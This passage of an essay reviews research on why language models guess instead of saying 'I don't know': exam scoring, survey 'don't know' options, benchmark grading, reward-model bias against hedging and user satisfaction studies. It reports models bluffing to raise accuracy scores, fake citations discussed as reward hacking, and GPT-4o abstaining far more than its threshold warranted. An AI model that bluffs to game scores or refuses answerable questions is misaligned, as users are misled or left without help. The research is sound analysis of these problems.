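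Not every study finds that skipping questions hurts women's scores. Funk and Perrone (2016), in *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, randomly varied which questions carried penalties for wrong answers in a microeconomics exam taken by more than 500 students at a Spanish university. Women outscored men on questions with and without penalties, and by more on those with penalties. Risk aversion changed which questions students answered but not their overall scores.

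These results are easier to reconcile if the number of points people lose by skipping a question depends on their partial knowledge of the answer. Under formula scoring, people who skip blind guesses lose nothing on average, but a strong student who can usually narrow four options to two loses an average of a third of a point each time. That would explain why the losses in Chile and among the Dutch radiologists fell mostly on people who knew more.

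Examiners can recover some of this half-knowledge by asking for more than a single choice. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* describes exams in which students cross out options they believe are wrong. The average share of answers each student left blank was 5.3 percentage points lower than under penalties for wrong answers. Examiners can also let people spread their answer across the options according to how sure they are, much as Bickel's students did. In an experiment of this kind with money at stake, women scored higher than men on tests of fluid intelligence (Petrova, 2026, *Women score higher than men on fluid intelligence tests*).

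### "Don't know" in surveys

Survey respondents lose no marks for wrong answers, so they have less reason to fear them, but they may want to finish quickly. Survey researchers disagree about whether offering "don't know" lets honest people admit ignorance or gives lazy people a way to avoid thinking.

Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues argued in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* (2002) that offering a no-opinion option makes researchers miss real opinions without making the remaining answers any better. They analysed nine experiments from three household surveys and found that people with the least education were the most drawn to the option. They took this as a sign of satisficing, meaning that respondents settle for an acceptable answer to save effort. Many polling organisations have stopped offering a no-opinion option.

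*Estimating public opinion from surveys* (Elkjær and Wlezien, 2024) tested that advice online. It asked 4,810 Americans about eight policies and showed a randomly chosen half of them a "don't know" option, though everyone could skip questions. Respondents without the option skipped 10 of 19,240 questions, while those with it declined to answer 2,868, or 15%. The rate reached 38.5% on whether to keep the estate tax. One respondent, asked about that tax again without the option, wrote to complain that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

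Offering "don't know" made little difference to the overall balance of support and opposition among people who gave an opinion, but it mattered more among those who knew little about politics. When people in that group had to choose, they split about evenly on the estate tax, as they would if they were guessing at random. When "don't know" was available, only 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax. On three of the eight issues, though, the poorly informed did not shift as the researchers had predicted, so guessing cannot fully explain the results.

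Questions of fact are closer to what people ask an AI assistant, and they allow a sharper test because researchers can check whether someone who says "don't know" could have given the right answer. Pew Research Center (2010) worried that adding "or don't you know" to a question would understate public knowledge, because a person who is fairly sure that unemployment is near 10% might decline to answer. The political scientist Jeffery Mondak argued more generally that a "don't know" option hides partial knowledge, and that it distorts comparisons between groups because people with some personalities guess more readily. He recommended leaving the option out, as designers of educational tests do.

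Most experiments have found little evidence of partial knowledge behind "don't know" answers. Sturgis, Allum and Smith reported this in *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys*, and Robert Luskin and John Bullock reached the same conclusion in 2011 from a randomised experiment with live interviewers. Brown and Pope (2021), in *Mechanical Turk and the “Don’t Know” Option*, repeated Luskin and Bullock's experiment on two online platforms and got the same result.

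On a third platform, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, workers did use "don't know" to hide knowledge. Brown and Pope attribute this to the workers' experience with attention checks and other quality controls, which had taught them to avoid errors.

The share of people who say "don't know" to a question also indicates how confident the rest are in their answers, and this information is lost when everyone is forced to answer. Graham (2021), in *“We Don’t Know” Means “They’re Not Sure”*, compared 161 questions from 11 surveys and found that the share saying "don't know" explained about half the variation in average confidence among those who answered.

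### What could apply to a language model

In both exams and surveys, a "don't know" option removes some right answers along with wrong ones. The ratio depends on the question. On true-false tests, the Dutch radiologists lost about one right answer for each wrong answer they avoided, and the Maastricht students lost slightly more than one. Guesses are much less likely to be right when a question doesn't list options. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini's guesses added about ten wrong answers for each right one.

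This arithmetic applies to any test-taker, human or AI. Luck also affects any test-taker's score, although there is less of it to remove from a benchmark with thousands of questions than from the radiologists' tests of about 100.

The traditional penalty for wrong answers works poorly on open questions. It is meant to cancel the gain from blind guessing, so it shrinks as the number of possible answers grows. For a birthday with 365 equally likely dates, it would be 1/364 of a point. Anyone who wants a model to abstain on open questions has to justify a larger penalty by the harm that wrong answers do.

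Fear of losing points, moral scruples about guessing and the wish to finish a questionnaire are human motives, and these studies don't show that models have equivalents. The gender gaps are also findings about people. Models still differ, for whatever reason, in how readily they answer when unsure, as GPT-5-mini and o4-mini did on SimpleQA. The closest human parallel is the Mechanical Turk workers, who were cautious because of how others had treated their past mistakes. Developers similarly shape a model's behaviour through rewards and penalties.

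Examiners who abandoned penalties for wrong answers wanted to measure knowledge alone and to be fair to timid students. Neither aim matters much to someone choosing an assistant. A buyer can't use knowledge that is missing from the assistant's answers, but also has to deal with the consequences of false ones, and a low mark isn't unfair to a program. Ravesloot and colleagues acknowledge a similar point about doctors, who should be able to tell whether they know enough to make an informed guess. If a test is meant to assess that ability, it should partly measure willingness to say "don't know".

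## Benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining

Most benchmarks for language models score a wrong answer the same as a blank, as the SAT has done since 2016. The companies that build the models use these scores to decide which version to sell and how to advertise it.

### From a score to a sale

Suppose a developer trains two versions of a model with the same factual knowledge. On 10 questions in every 100, one version abstains and the other guesses, with a 30% chance of being right each time. The version that guesses scores three points higher on average. If the developer picks the higher-scoring version, it keeps the one that guesses and the training method that produced it, even if nobody on the team wanted a model that guesses.

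Companies then publish the scores in launch announcements, typically as percentages in a table beside those of rival models. A reader who sees only accuracy can't tell whether the remaining replies were wrong answers or abstentions. On SimpleQA, for example, an accuracy table would have shown OpenAI's GPT-5 model scoring slightly below the older o4-mini, which made far more errors. A company can publish the error rates too, as OpenAI did in that case, but then it has to explain why the model with the lower accuracy is the better one.

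The last step, from a higher score to more customers, is an inference. Kalai and colleagues don't measure how sales respond to benchmark scores, and buyers may care more about price, habit or their own trials. But even if scores don't affect sales, they affect development whenever a team uses them to choose between versions.

### Ten influential tests

Kalai and colleagues surveyed the grading rules of ten influential benchmarks. The survey first appeared in their September 2025 preprint, then in their April 2026 *Nature* article.

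| Benchmark | What it tests | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | The right option |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional subjects | The right option |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | The right option |
| BBH | Assorted reasoning problems | The right option or an exact match |
| MATH (hardest level) | Competition mathematics | An answer equivalent to the official one |
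| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | An answer equivalent to the official one |
| HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) | Expert knowledge in many fields | The right option or an equivalent answer |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | Passing automatic checks |
| SWE-bench | Repairing real software | A patch that passes the tests |
| WildBench | Requests from real users | A grade from 1 to 10 |

WildBench is the only one that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. On the other nine, "I don't know" earns nothing.

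The value of a guess depends on the test's format. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that abstained on 20 of every 100 would score five points lower on average than it would by guessing, even if it knew nothing about those 20. On SWE-bench, a model that reports that it couldn't find the fault gets the same zero as one that submits a broken patch, though the broken patch may waste a programmer's afternoon. Several of the tests, including HLE and both mathematics tests, use a language model as the grader. OpenAI's preprint notes that these graders sometimes accept a wrong answer that sounds right, which raises the expected score from bluffing slightly above what the rules intend.

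Even WildBench, in which a language model grades each reply against a rubric, may not favour abstaining. Kalai and colleagues infer from the rubric's wording that "I don't know" could get a lower grade than a "fair" reply containing invented facts, but they did not test how the model grades such replies.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, but the survey helps show why the existing tests for hallucination aren't enough. The preprint argues that one more test can't outweigh all the others. It compares hallucination with the overuse of "Certainly" to open a reply. A developer can fix that habit with a single test because dropping the word has almost no effect on any other score, whereas guessing less lowers the score on nearly every accuracy test.

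A penalty for errors on one test can be too small to offset the gains from guessing on the others. Continuing the earlier example, suppose the developer averages ten tests, nine of which mark only accuracy while the tenth deducts L points for each error. On 10 of every 100 questions in each test, the model could guess with a 30% chance of being right. Guessing gains 3 points on each of the nine tests, or 27 in total, and changes the tenth score by 3 − 7L. It therefore raises the average whenever L is below about 4.3, which includes the common penalty of one point.

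Some developers and testers now report errors. Anthropic's 2026 technical report on Claude Opus 4.6 used the net score, and AA-Omniscience, a leaderboard from the testing company Artificial Analysis, deducts points for wrong answers. Two examples don't show how common this has become. Both add a measure without changing the existing accuracy tests, an approach that Kalai and colleagues expected to fall short. Their preprint quotes the 2025 AI Index, an annual report on the field, as saying that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction".

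### Two answers that have to agree

An invented answer often changes between attempts, while a known fact usually stays the same. The preprint describes asking DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and telling it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. A program that compared the replies would have detected the problem without having the right answer.

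Kalai and colleagues tested how a simple safeguard affects a model's score on SimpleQA. They used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were leading models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic in late 2025. Each model first answered normally. With the safeguard, it generated two answers, and the system abstained unless the two agreed.

Accuracy fell for all four models. Gemini 3 Pro dropped from 71% to 61%, and GPT-5 from 49% to 42%.

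Accuracy would be expected to fall, because a model is less likely to answer correctly twice than once. Suppose a model is right on half of 100 questions and otherwise gives a different wrong answer at each attempt. Without the check, it gives about 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones. With the check, if the attempts are independent, it gives about 25 right answers and almost no wrong ones, and abstains on the rest. Its accuracy halves, though nearly all the answers the user now receives are correct. The check doesn't catch errors that the model repeats, and the provider has to pay for two answers instead of one.

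The researchers then ran the comparison with an open rubric, which states the scoring rule in each question. The version with the check now scored higher at every penalty they tested. Without the check, the models did badly at the larger penalties, even with the rule in the question. The scores below, in points per 100 questions, are from the *Nature* article's supplementary data, as quoted in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026).

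| Without the check | Score at L = 3 | Score at L = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −5 | −150 |
| Grok 4 | −17 | −119 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −20 | −101 |
| GPT-5 | −31 | −134 |
| Always abstains | 0 | 0 |

A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have beaten all four models at both penalties. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough to match that program. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first of the four at L = 3 and last at L = 9, so the ranking depends heavily on the penalty. At L = 9, the instructions told models to answer only when they were at least 90% sure, and each error lost nine points. Gemini 3 Pro lost 150 points, so it must have been wrong on at least 17 questions in every 100.

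This is good evidence that accuracy marking penalises a safeguard that users who seriously dislike errors would want, but it doesn't show that a company built such a safeguard and dropped it to protect its scores. Three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI, but its model, GPT-5, came last of the four models at the smaller penalty and third at the larger one.

### Putting the penalty in the question

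Kalai and colleagues propose to fix this by adding open rubrics to established tests such as SWE-bench rather than creating another test of hallucination. OpenAI's preprint describes the rubric as a penalty for mistakes, while the later article describes it as credit for abstaining. Both versions also state how confident the model should be before it answers.

Earlier hallucination tests often penalised errors without telling the model. The preprint argues that tests should state the penalty, partly because developers are unlikely to agree on the right hidden one. If the question states the threshold, developers can accept the marking as fair even when the threshold is arbitrary or random.

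A stated threshold also lets a tester ask the same questions at several thresholds and see whether the model adjusts. The preprint calls a model that adjusts correctly "behaviourally calibrated". Such a model doesn't have to state a probability, but it has to give the most useful reply that meets the required confidence. At a threshold of 90%, at least 90% of its answers, not counting abstentions, should be right. A score below zero means that a model has failed this check, and all four models scored below zero at both thresholds.

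The preprint acknowledges that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained is crude. If a model were asked for Kalai's birthday, the reply "sometime in autumn" would be true and somewhat useful, but it would not fit any of the three categories well. A biography with one wrong date and a biography of an imaginary person both count as wrong, unless the grader counts the false statements separately.

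How a grader identifies abstentions can also change the count considerably. When Moon tested a group of small open models with a stated threshold, a language model grader classed about 20% of the replies as abstentions. In more than a third of those, the first sentence contained no phrase such as "I don't know" or "not sure". For three of the four model families, nearly all abstentions lacked such a phrase in the first sentence, so a program that searched only there would have missed almost all of them. A provider that publishes an abstention rate therefore has to explain how it counted abstentions.

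### Whether models follow a stated penalty

An open rubric can improve a model's behaviour on a test only if the model acts on it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, about a similar rule, that stating the threshold provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model knows its own chance of being right.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, questions that stated a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models kept answering almost every question, even on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Explicitly telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

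The researchers also asked each model how confident it was, and calculated what it would have scored if it had answered only when its stated confidence was high enough. On HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 and above, all ten models would have done better this way, so their stated confidence contained information that they didn't use when deciding whether to answer. But all ten would still have scored below zero. A model with accurate confidence can't lose points on average by following it, so their stated confidence was also too high.

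GPT-5-mini's presence among the ten is puzzling, because it had abstained on most SimpleQA questions even though no penalty was mentioned. Perhaps models abstain more readily when they can't recall a name or date than when they can reason their way to some answer.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a similar test of 11 leading models on school mathematics, medical questions and GPQA. Its prompts explicitly offered "I don't know" as a reply, stated the points for each outcome and asked the model to maximise its expected reward. Moon reviews that study and others and concludes that penalties in the prompt had only a partial effect on abstention. Models can also be too cautious. Moon cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, meaning that it should have answered whenever it had more than a 10% chance of being right.

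An open rubric gives the model both permission to abstain and a confidence threshold for answering. Moon's own experiment separates the two. The main test used twelve open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, drawn from four families at three stages of training each. Moon asked them 500 short factual questions under the threshold rule from the *Nature* article. In some runs, Moon added a line asking for only an answer or the words "I abstain". The table shows the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

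| | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Offering "I abstain" as a reply greatly changed how often the models abstained, but changing the threshold had almost no effect. Without that option, the models abstained slightly less at a threshold of 90% than at 50%, though a higher threshold should make them abstain more. At 75%, several rewordings of the rule produced abstention rates between 10% and 35%. Simply asking the model to say "I don't know" when it didn't know, with no threshold, produced a rate of 55%.

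The models also made inconsistent decisions on individual questions. For instance, a model might decline to answer at one threshold and then answer at a stricter one, though no fixed belief about its chance of being right could justify both decisions. On average, the twelve models gave contradictory decisions on about 14% of the questions, and the released version of OLMo 3 did so on 40%.

To test whether the problem was that the models couldn't judge their own chances of being right, Moon showed each model its earlier answer, told it the probability that the answer was right, and asked whether it would give the answer or abstain under a stated threshold. On a measure where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the twelve models averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers and could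 choose "I abstain", raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstentions by only about 3 percentage points.

These models are much weaker than the ones companies sell. In Moon's comparison on a related set of SimpleQA questions, none of the four released small models abstained detectably more at a 90% threshold than at 75%, whereas the four leading models Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more at higher thresholds. So a model's size or training may partly explain why it can't follow a threshold. There are exceptions among open models, such as the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which scored well above zero at a 75% threshold without the added line.

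Moon's results also suggest that open-rubric benchmarks can be misread. A developer could use one line of text to raise a model's abstention rate from 20% to 91% and present this as better judgement, even though the model responds no more to the threshold than before. To rule that out, a benchmark would have to report how abstention changes with the threshold and which questions the model answered.

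A model might also learn to abstain only when a question looks like an exam and keep guessing everywhere else, which would not help ordinary users, who seldom state a threshold. The released version of OLMo 3 shows something like this pattern. It abstained on 80% of questions under a rule with a 50% threshold and on 12% with no rule, and the 12% figure is closer to what an ordinary user would get. But models can also abstain unprompted, as GPT-5-mini did on SimpleQA without a rubric. Nobody can tell from an open-rubric score alone whether a new model will abstain without a rubric, so a benchmark would need to include some questions that don't have one.

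### Objections to the explanation

*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025), the most direct published criticism of the paper, denies that incentives cause hallucination. It attributes hallucination to the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. A transformer continues text according to patterns in its training data. Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that it has no representation of what it knows, and that its word probabilities measure how familiar text is rather than how likely it is to be true. When the training data is thin, it fills the gap with text that fits those patterns. In their view, rewarding abstention would only teach it another pattern of words, "I don't know", with no basis for using it at the right moments.

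They instead propose an external component called a Licensing Oracle. It checks each factual claim against a structured store of facts and forces the system to abstain if the claim fails. They report that it prevented every false answer in their experiments.

Kalai and colleagues agree that hallucinations originate in pretraining, and they use benchmark scoring to explain only why later training fails to remove them. The disagreement is over whether a model can tell, without outside help, when it is likely to be wrong. According to OpenAI's summary of the research, hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain.

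The SimpleQA results support OpenAI's position here. Whatever the mechanism, GPT-5-mini abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong, and it had no database to consult. Ackermann and Emanuilov have a stronger case if their claim is that the signal behind these abstentions is weak, since more than half of the answers the model gave were still false.

The oracle that Ackermann and Emanuilov propose also doesn't solve the scoring problem. Replacing a wrong answer with an abstention leaves the accuracy score unchanged, so a company would get no credit on nine of the ten benchmarks for building one. An oracle can also confirm only facts that someone has already put into its store. Ackermann and Emanuilov are promoting their own system, which is as good a reason for caution as the other side's connection to OpenAI.

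*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) raises a narrower difficulty, which it presents as complementing Kalai and colleagues' argument rather than correcting it. A model may give a false answer because it can't retrieve the fact or because its training rewarded it for not abstaining. These causes are hard to distinguish from the model's output, since either can produce the same false answer, such as an invented birthday. Kalai and colleagues name both causes but don't separate them empirically.

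The agreement check shows which behaviour the marking favours, but it doesn't show whether the marking caused that behaviour, because the researchers applied it to finished models. To find out, someone would have to train copies of the same model under different marking schemes and compare how often they guess.

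## How users and raters judge confident and hedged answers

Unlike benchmarks, which have written marking rules, human raters often just pick the reply they prefer. Developers also train assistants on these preferences, so if raters dislike "I'm not sure", an assistant can learn to stop saying it.

Liking an answer, trusting it and benefiting from it are different. Users show that they like an answer through ratings and votes, and that they trust it by acting on it without checking it first. Whether they benefit depends on what happens next. For example, a traveller can like and trust a confident reply about the time of the last train, then miss the train because the reply was wrong.

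### From a vote to a habit

The usual way to train on people's judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the better of two replies to the same prompt. Training takes far more judgements than people can supply, so engineers build a second model, called a reward model, which scores replies to a prompt to predict what people would choose.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the standard formula. If the reward model scores two replies R₁ and R₂, its predicted probability that a person would choose the first is

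1/(1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

Engineers train the reward model to assign the highest possible probability to the choices people made, which amounts to judging its predictions of human preferences by the logarithmic scoring rule. They then train the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

Training an assistant on raters' choices can turn a mild preference into a strong habit. Suppose hedged replies win 45% of comparisons with plain replies that are otherwise just as good. The best-fitting difference in score is ln(0.45/0.55), so a hedge lowers a reply's score by about 0.2 points. An assistant that simply maximised its score would then never hedge, even though hedged replies won nearly half the comparisons. In practice, engineers limit how much training can change the assistant, and other reward signals may favour hedging.

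A reward model could also learn the more useful rule of favoring hedging when an answer is wrong and penalizing it when the answer is right. But it can learn this from people's choices only if they notice which answers are wrong.

### What raters notice

Raters can see immediately that a reply declines to answer, but they may need several minutes to find a factual error. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers marked errors in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models, and another group rated the texts' overall quality from 1 to 5. Declining a reasonable request lowered the quality rating more than any other fault, and factual errors lowered it much less. Raters also agreed much more about which replies had declined (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about which contained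 factual errors (0.64).

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or authoritatively. They then checked a sample of the replies themselves and compared their findings with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the writing was assertive. Assertiveness also correlated with rated quality (0.68), though this may partly be because good replies tend to sound assertive.

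In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for hedging in four datasets used to train a reward model. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. Phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so raters seem to have disliked expressions of uncertainty without favoring expressions of certainty. But the comparison didn't control for the quality of the answers, and the hedged ones may have been worse.

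More recent work finds that the penalty for hedging depends on the setting. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) used software to identify which features of a reply predicted people's choices in seven datasets, after controlling for length. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered a reply's chance of being preferred by 14 percentage points, while giving direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question raised it by 7. In PRISM, where people discussed contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, asserting a definitive opinion lowered the chance by 8 points, but declining to give any opinion lowered it by 14.

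Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers before the analysis, so their figures cover advice and opinions. These figures provide little evidence about how raters treat "I don't know" in reply to a factual question, such as one about someone's birthday.

Raters' judgments of answers to factual questions depend heavily on whether they have the correct answer in front of them. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes a small test in which people judged 100 answers with a reference answer available and showed no bias against hedging. Language models acting as judges did show this bias, which may matter for tests such as WildBench that use a model as the grader. A developer could therefore remove much of the human penalty for hedging by giving raters an answer key, but only for questions with known answers.

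Developers can also ask for ratings of honesty directly. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for producing preference data, includes a grading prompt for judging whether a reply's confidence matches its correctness. Under this prompt, "I guess" and "probably" count as signs of uncertainty, and a reply earns credit for admitting doubt about the part of an answer that warrants it.

### What reward models learn from them

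Zhou and colleagues also tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project, trained on the four datasets. They gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings averaged a score of 4.03, those expressing certainty 0.82, and those expressing doubt −1.86.

Under the formula above, the gap between plain and doubtful openings implies that people would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time, but the human raters' preference was much weaker. The exact figure means little because the openings are fragments without an answer, unlike the replies the reward model was trained on. Still, the result shows that a reward model can exaggerate a slight human bias.

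Leng and colleagues had reward models score two copies of the same answer, so that differences in quality could not affect the scores. They added a high confidence rating (7 to 10 out of 10) to one copy and a low one (0 to 3) to the other. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy better, even when raters had rejected the answer. The researchers also compared two language models before and after preference training. The models' confidence ratings on a quiz varied before the training and were mostly high afterward.

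Those tests used models that are now old. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) repeated them on the OpenAssistant model and four newer ones, including the top model in a public ranking of reward models. They began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and others with "The answer is". In their view, a good reward model should rank a plain correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer.

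All five models reversed the bottom of that order, scoring plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones significantly more often than not. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

When the researchers then removed the part of each model's internal signal that corresponded to hedging, the models favoured plain wording on questions they had ranked correctly and hedged wording on questions they had got wrong. So the models had some information about when doubt was appropriate, but their general bias against hedging had been hiding it.

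These experiments are good evidence that the bias persists in published reward models. The newer ones have at most 8 billion parameters, though, and companies don't publish the reward models behind their main products. The experiments also compared hedged answers with plain ones and didn't test replies that give no answer.

### Votes at a ranking site

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a website where visitors enter a prompt, read replies from two models and vote for the better one. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) sorted the replies in nearly 50,000 of these comparisons.

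| Kind of reply | Share of all contests won | Share won against an ordinary reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reply | 36% | |
| Declined for lack of ability or information | 16% | 13% |
| Declined on ethical grounds | 8% | 4% |

Ordinary replies won fewer than half their contests because voters can also declare a tie. The middle row comes closest to showing abstention, but it also includes replies from models that couldn't do the task, such as those without access to live data.

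Visitors clearly prefer a reply that attempts the task, but these votes can't show that they prefer a false answer to an honest "I don't know". In many contests the other model may have answered correctly, and visitors who voted for a correct answer were choosing the more useful reply.

Policy refusals complicate the evidence. Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request had a larger effect on Arena votes than any other feature, lowering a reply's chance of winning by 31 points. In the examples that showed this most strongly, models had correctly refused toxic requests while their opponents complied. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses votes from the same site to model how refusal policies affect market shares. But voting is free, so the votes are weak evidence of what people would pay for.

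### An abstention beside a wrong answer

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison missing from the Arena data. In February 2026, the researchers showed each of 599 American adults 18 general-knowledge questions on subjects such as health, law and physics, with replies prepared in advance using GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Half of the replies that gave an answer were correct, and half were deliberately false.

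One group received answers to all 18 questions. For the others, the system declined either 2 or 4 of the questions, with a message that it was unable to answer. Some participants also saw a reason, which was that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or had found conflicting information. Participants who saw no reason might have taken the message for a policy refusal, although the questions were harmless.

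The table shows average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5. The first two figures are approximate, calculated from the average for the group that saw only answers and the typical gap between correct and false answers.

| Reply | Satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | about 3.8 |
| False answer | about 3.0 |
| Declined, with a reason (2 of 18) | 1.91 |
| Declined, with a reason (4 of 18) | 1.41 |
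| Declined, no reason (2 of 18) | 1.23 |
| Declined, no reason (4 of 18) | 1.24 |

Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with no answer, although they rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones on a five-point scale. They apparently valued getting a specific answer even when they doubted it.

If these ratings are converted to the scale used earlier for error penalties, where a correct answer earns 1 and an abstention 0, a wrong answer earns about 0.6 to 0.7, depending on how often the system declined and whether it gave a reason. Because a wrong answer scores higher than an abstention, an assistant trained only to maximise satisfaction would always answer, however unlikely it was to be right. On a benchmark marked for accuracy, an abstention scores the same as a wrong answer, but under these ratings it would score lower.

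At the end, participants rated how competent, trustworthy and useful the system as a whole was, and whether they intended to use it in future. Nahar and colleagues combined these ratings into one score, which didn't differ significantly between the groups, even for people who had seen the system decline 4 of 18 questions. They cite an earlier study in which people found systems that withheld uncertain predictions just as competent and trustworthy as systems that always gave one.

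People who scored high on a measure of discomfort with uncertainty were an exception. They gave the system that always answered a rating 0.41 points higher than the systems that sometimes declined. They were also worse at telling correct answers from false ones, so the customers who most want an answer every time may be the easiest to mislead.

When a system declined some questions, participants rated its remaining answers no more accurate than those of a system that always answered. That was reasonable, since half of the remaining answers were false in every group. The study therefore doesn't show whether people would notice if abstaining made the other answers more reliable.

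The experiment was also short and artificial. The typical participant finished in under 17 minutes, had no use for the answers and wasn't harmed by a false one. The researchers asked about future use but didn't observe whether anyone came back, and nobody had to pay. The result is therefore strong evidence about what people like at first, but much weaker evidence about whether they would remain customers.

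Wording can partly soften the reaction. Giving a reason helped when the system declined 2 questions, but the gain was smaller and not statistically significant when it declined 4 (see table). Zheng, Hu and colleagues found a larger effect for policy refusals in *Let Them Down Easy!*, a study of 480 people. Offering general information without the risky details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. An assistant that lacks an answer could likewise say what it does know, such as which organisation keeps the relevant records.

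### Whether hedging helps the reader

Hedged answers may help people make better decisions even if people dislike them. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested this with 404 people who answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with wording such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants had less confidence in the system and relied on it less. Their own answers were more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer of the system's mistakes. The impersonal "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

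Zhou and colleagues studied the same question with a game. Players saw obscure questions about capital cities and replies from an AI called Marvin, then decided whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later. In a preliminary round that showed only the opening words of each reply, players relied on Marvin about 90% of the time when the opening was plain or expressed certainty. When it expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. An assistant that states an answer plainly therefore sounds confident to its users, even if nobody intended it to.

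In the main game, players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up, which is equivalent to an error penalty of L = 1. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so always relying on him would have scored zero overall. When he expressed certainty only about right answers and doubt only about wrong ones, players made the best choice 97% of the time.

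In another version, Marvin was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds. Players made the best choice in 76% of those rounds and in only 86% of the next 30, even though his wording was accurate again by then. When his early mistakes were to express doubt about right answers, players started lower, at 66%, but recovered to 98%. Unwarranted confidence seems to have hurt players' choices for longer than unwarranted doubt did. Each version had only 25 players, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth to screen out people who weren't trying.

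Outside such games, people seldom see a reliable signal of doubt. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) compared a model's internal estimate that an answer was right with the estimates of people who had read the answer and its explanation. The model's estimates were much closer to its actual accuracy, but its usual explanations didn't convey them. On multiple-choice questions, people mostly thought the models were more accurate than they were. Longer explanations made people more confident without making the answers any better. Rewording explanations to reflect the model's internal estimates brought people's estimates closer to its actual accuracy.

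Showing more uncertainty doesn't always help. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking doubt on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more without making them better at spotting its errors. A single rating for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final decisions. Marking doubt about particular relationships in the answer led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches, apparently because they treated the markings as a substitute for checking.

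### Confident human advisers

Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, describe experiments in which human advisers tried to sell their advice. The advisers were overconfident, which helped them sell, and competition between them made them more overconfident.

*Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a news report reposted by Crossing Wall Street, describes research by Moore in which volunteers guessed weights and could buy advice. Before buying, they could see how confident each adviser was but not which weights the adviser had chosen. Confident advisers found more buyers, so advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong before, but their attraction to confidence outweighed this. Answers did not become more precise when buyers could only take or leave a single adviser.

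If AI assistants compete in the same way, a provider has more reason to make its assistant sound sure when users can easily switch to a rival. The comparison is loose because the advisers chose how confident to sound to win each sale, while a company shapes an assistant's wording in advance for millions of conversations. Some AI customers also test assistants for months before buying, so they have much more evidence of accuracy than the volunteers had.

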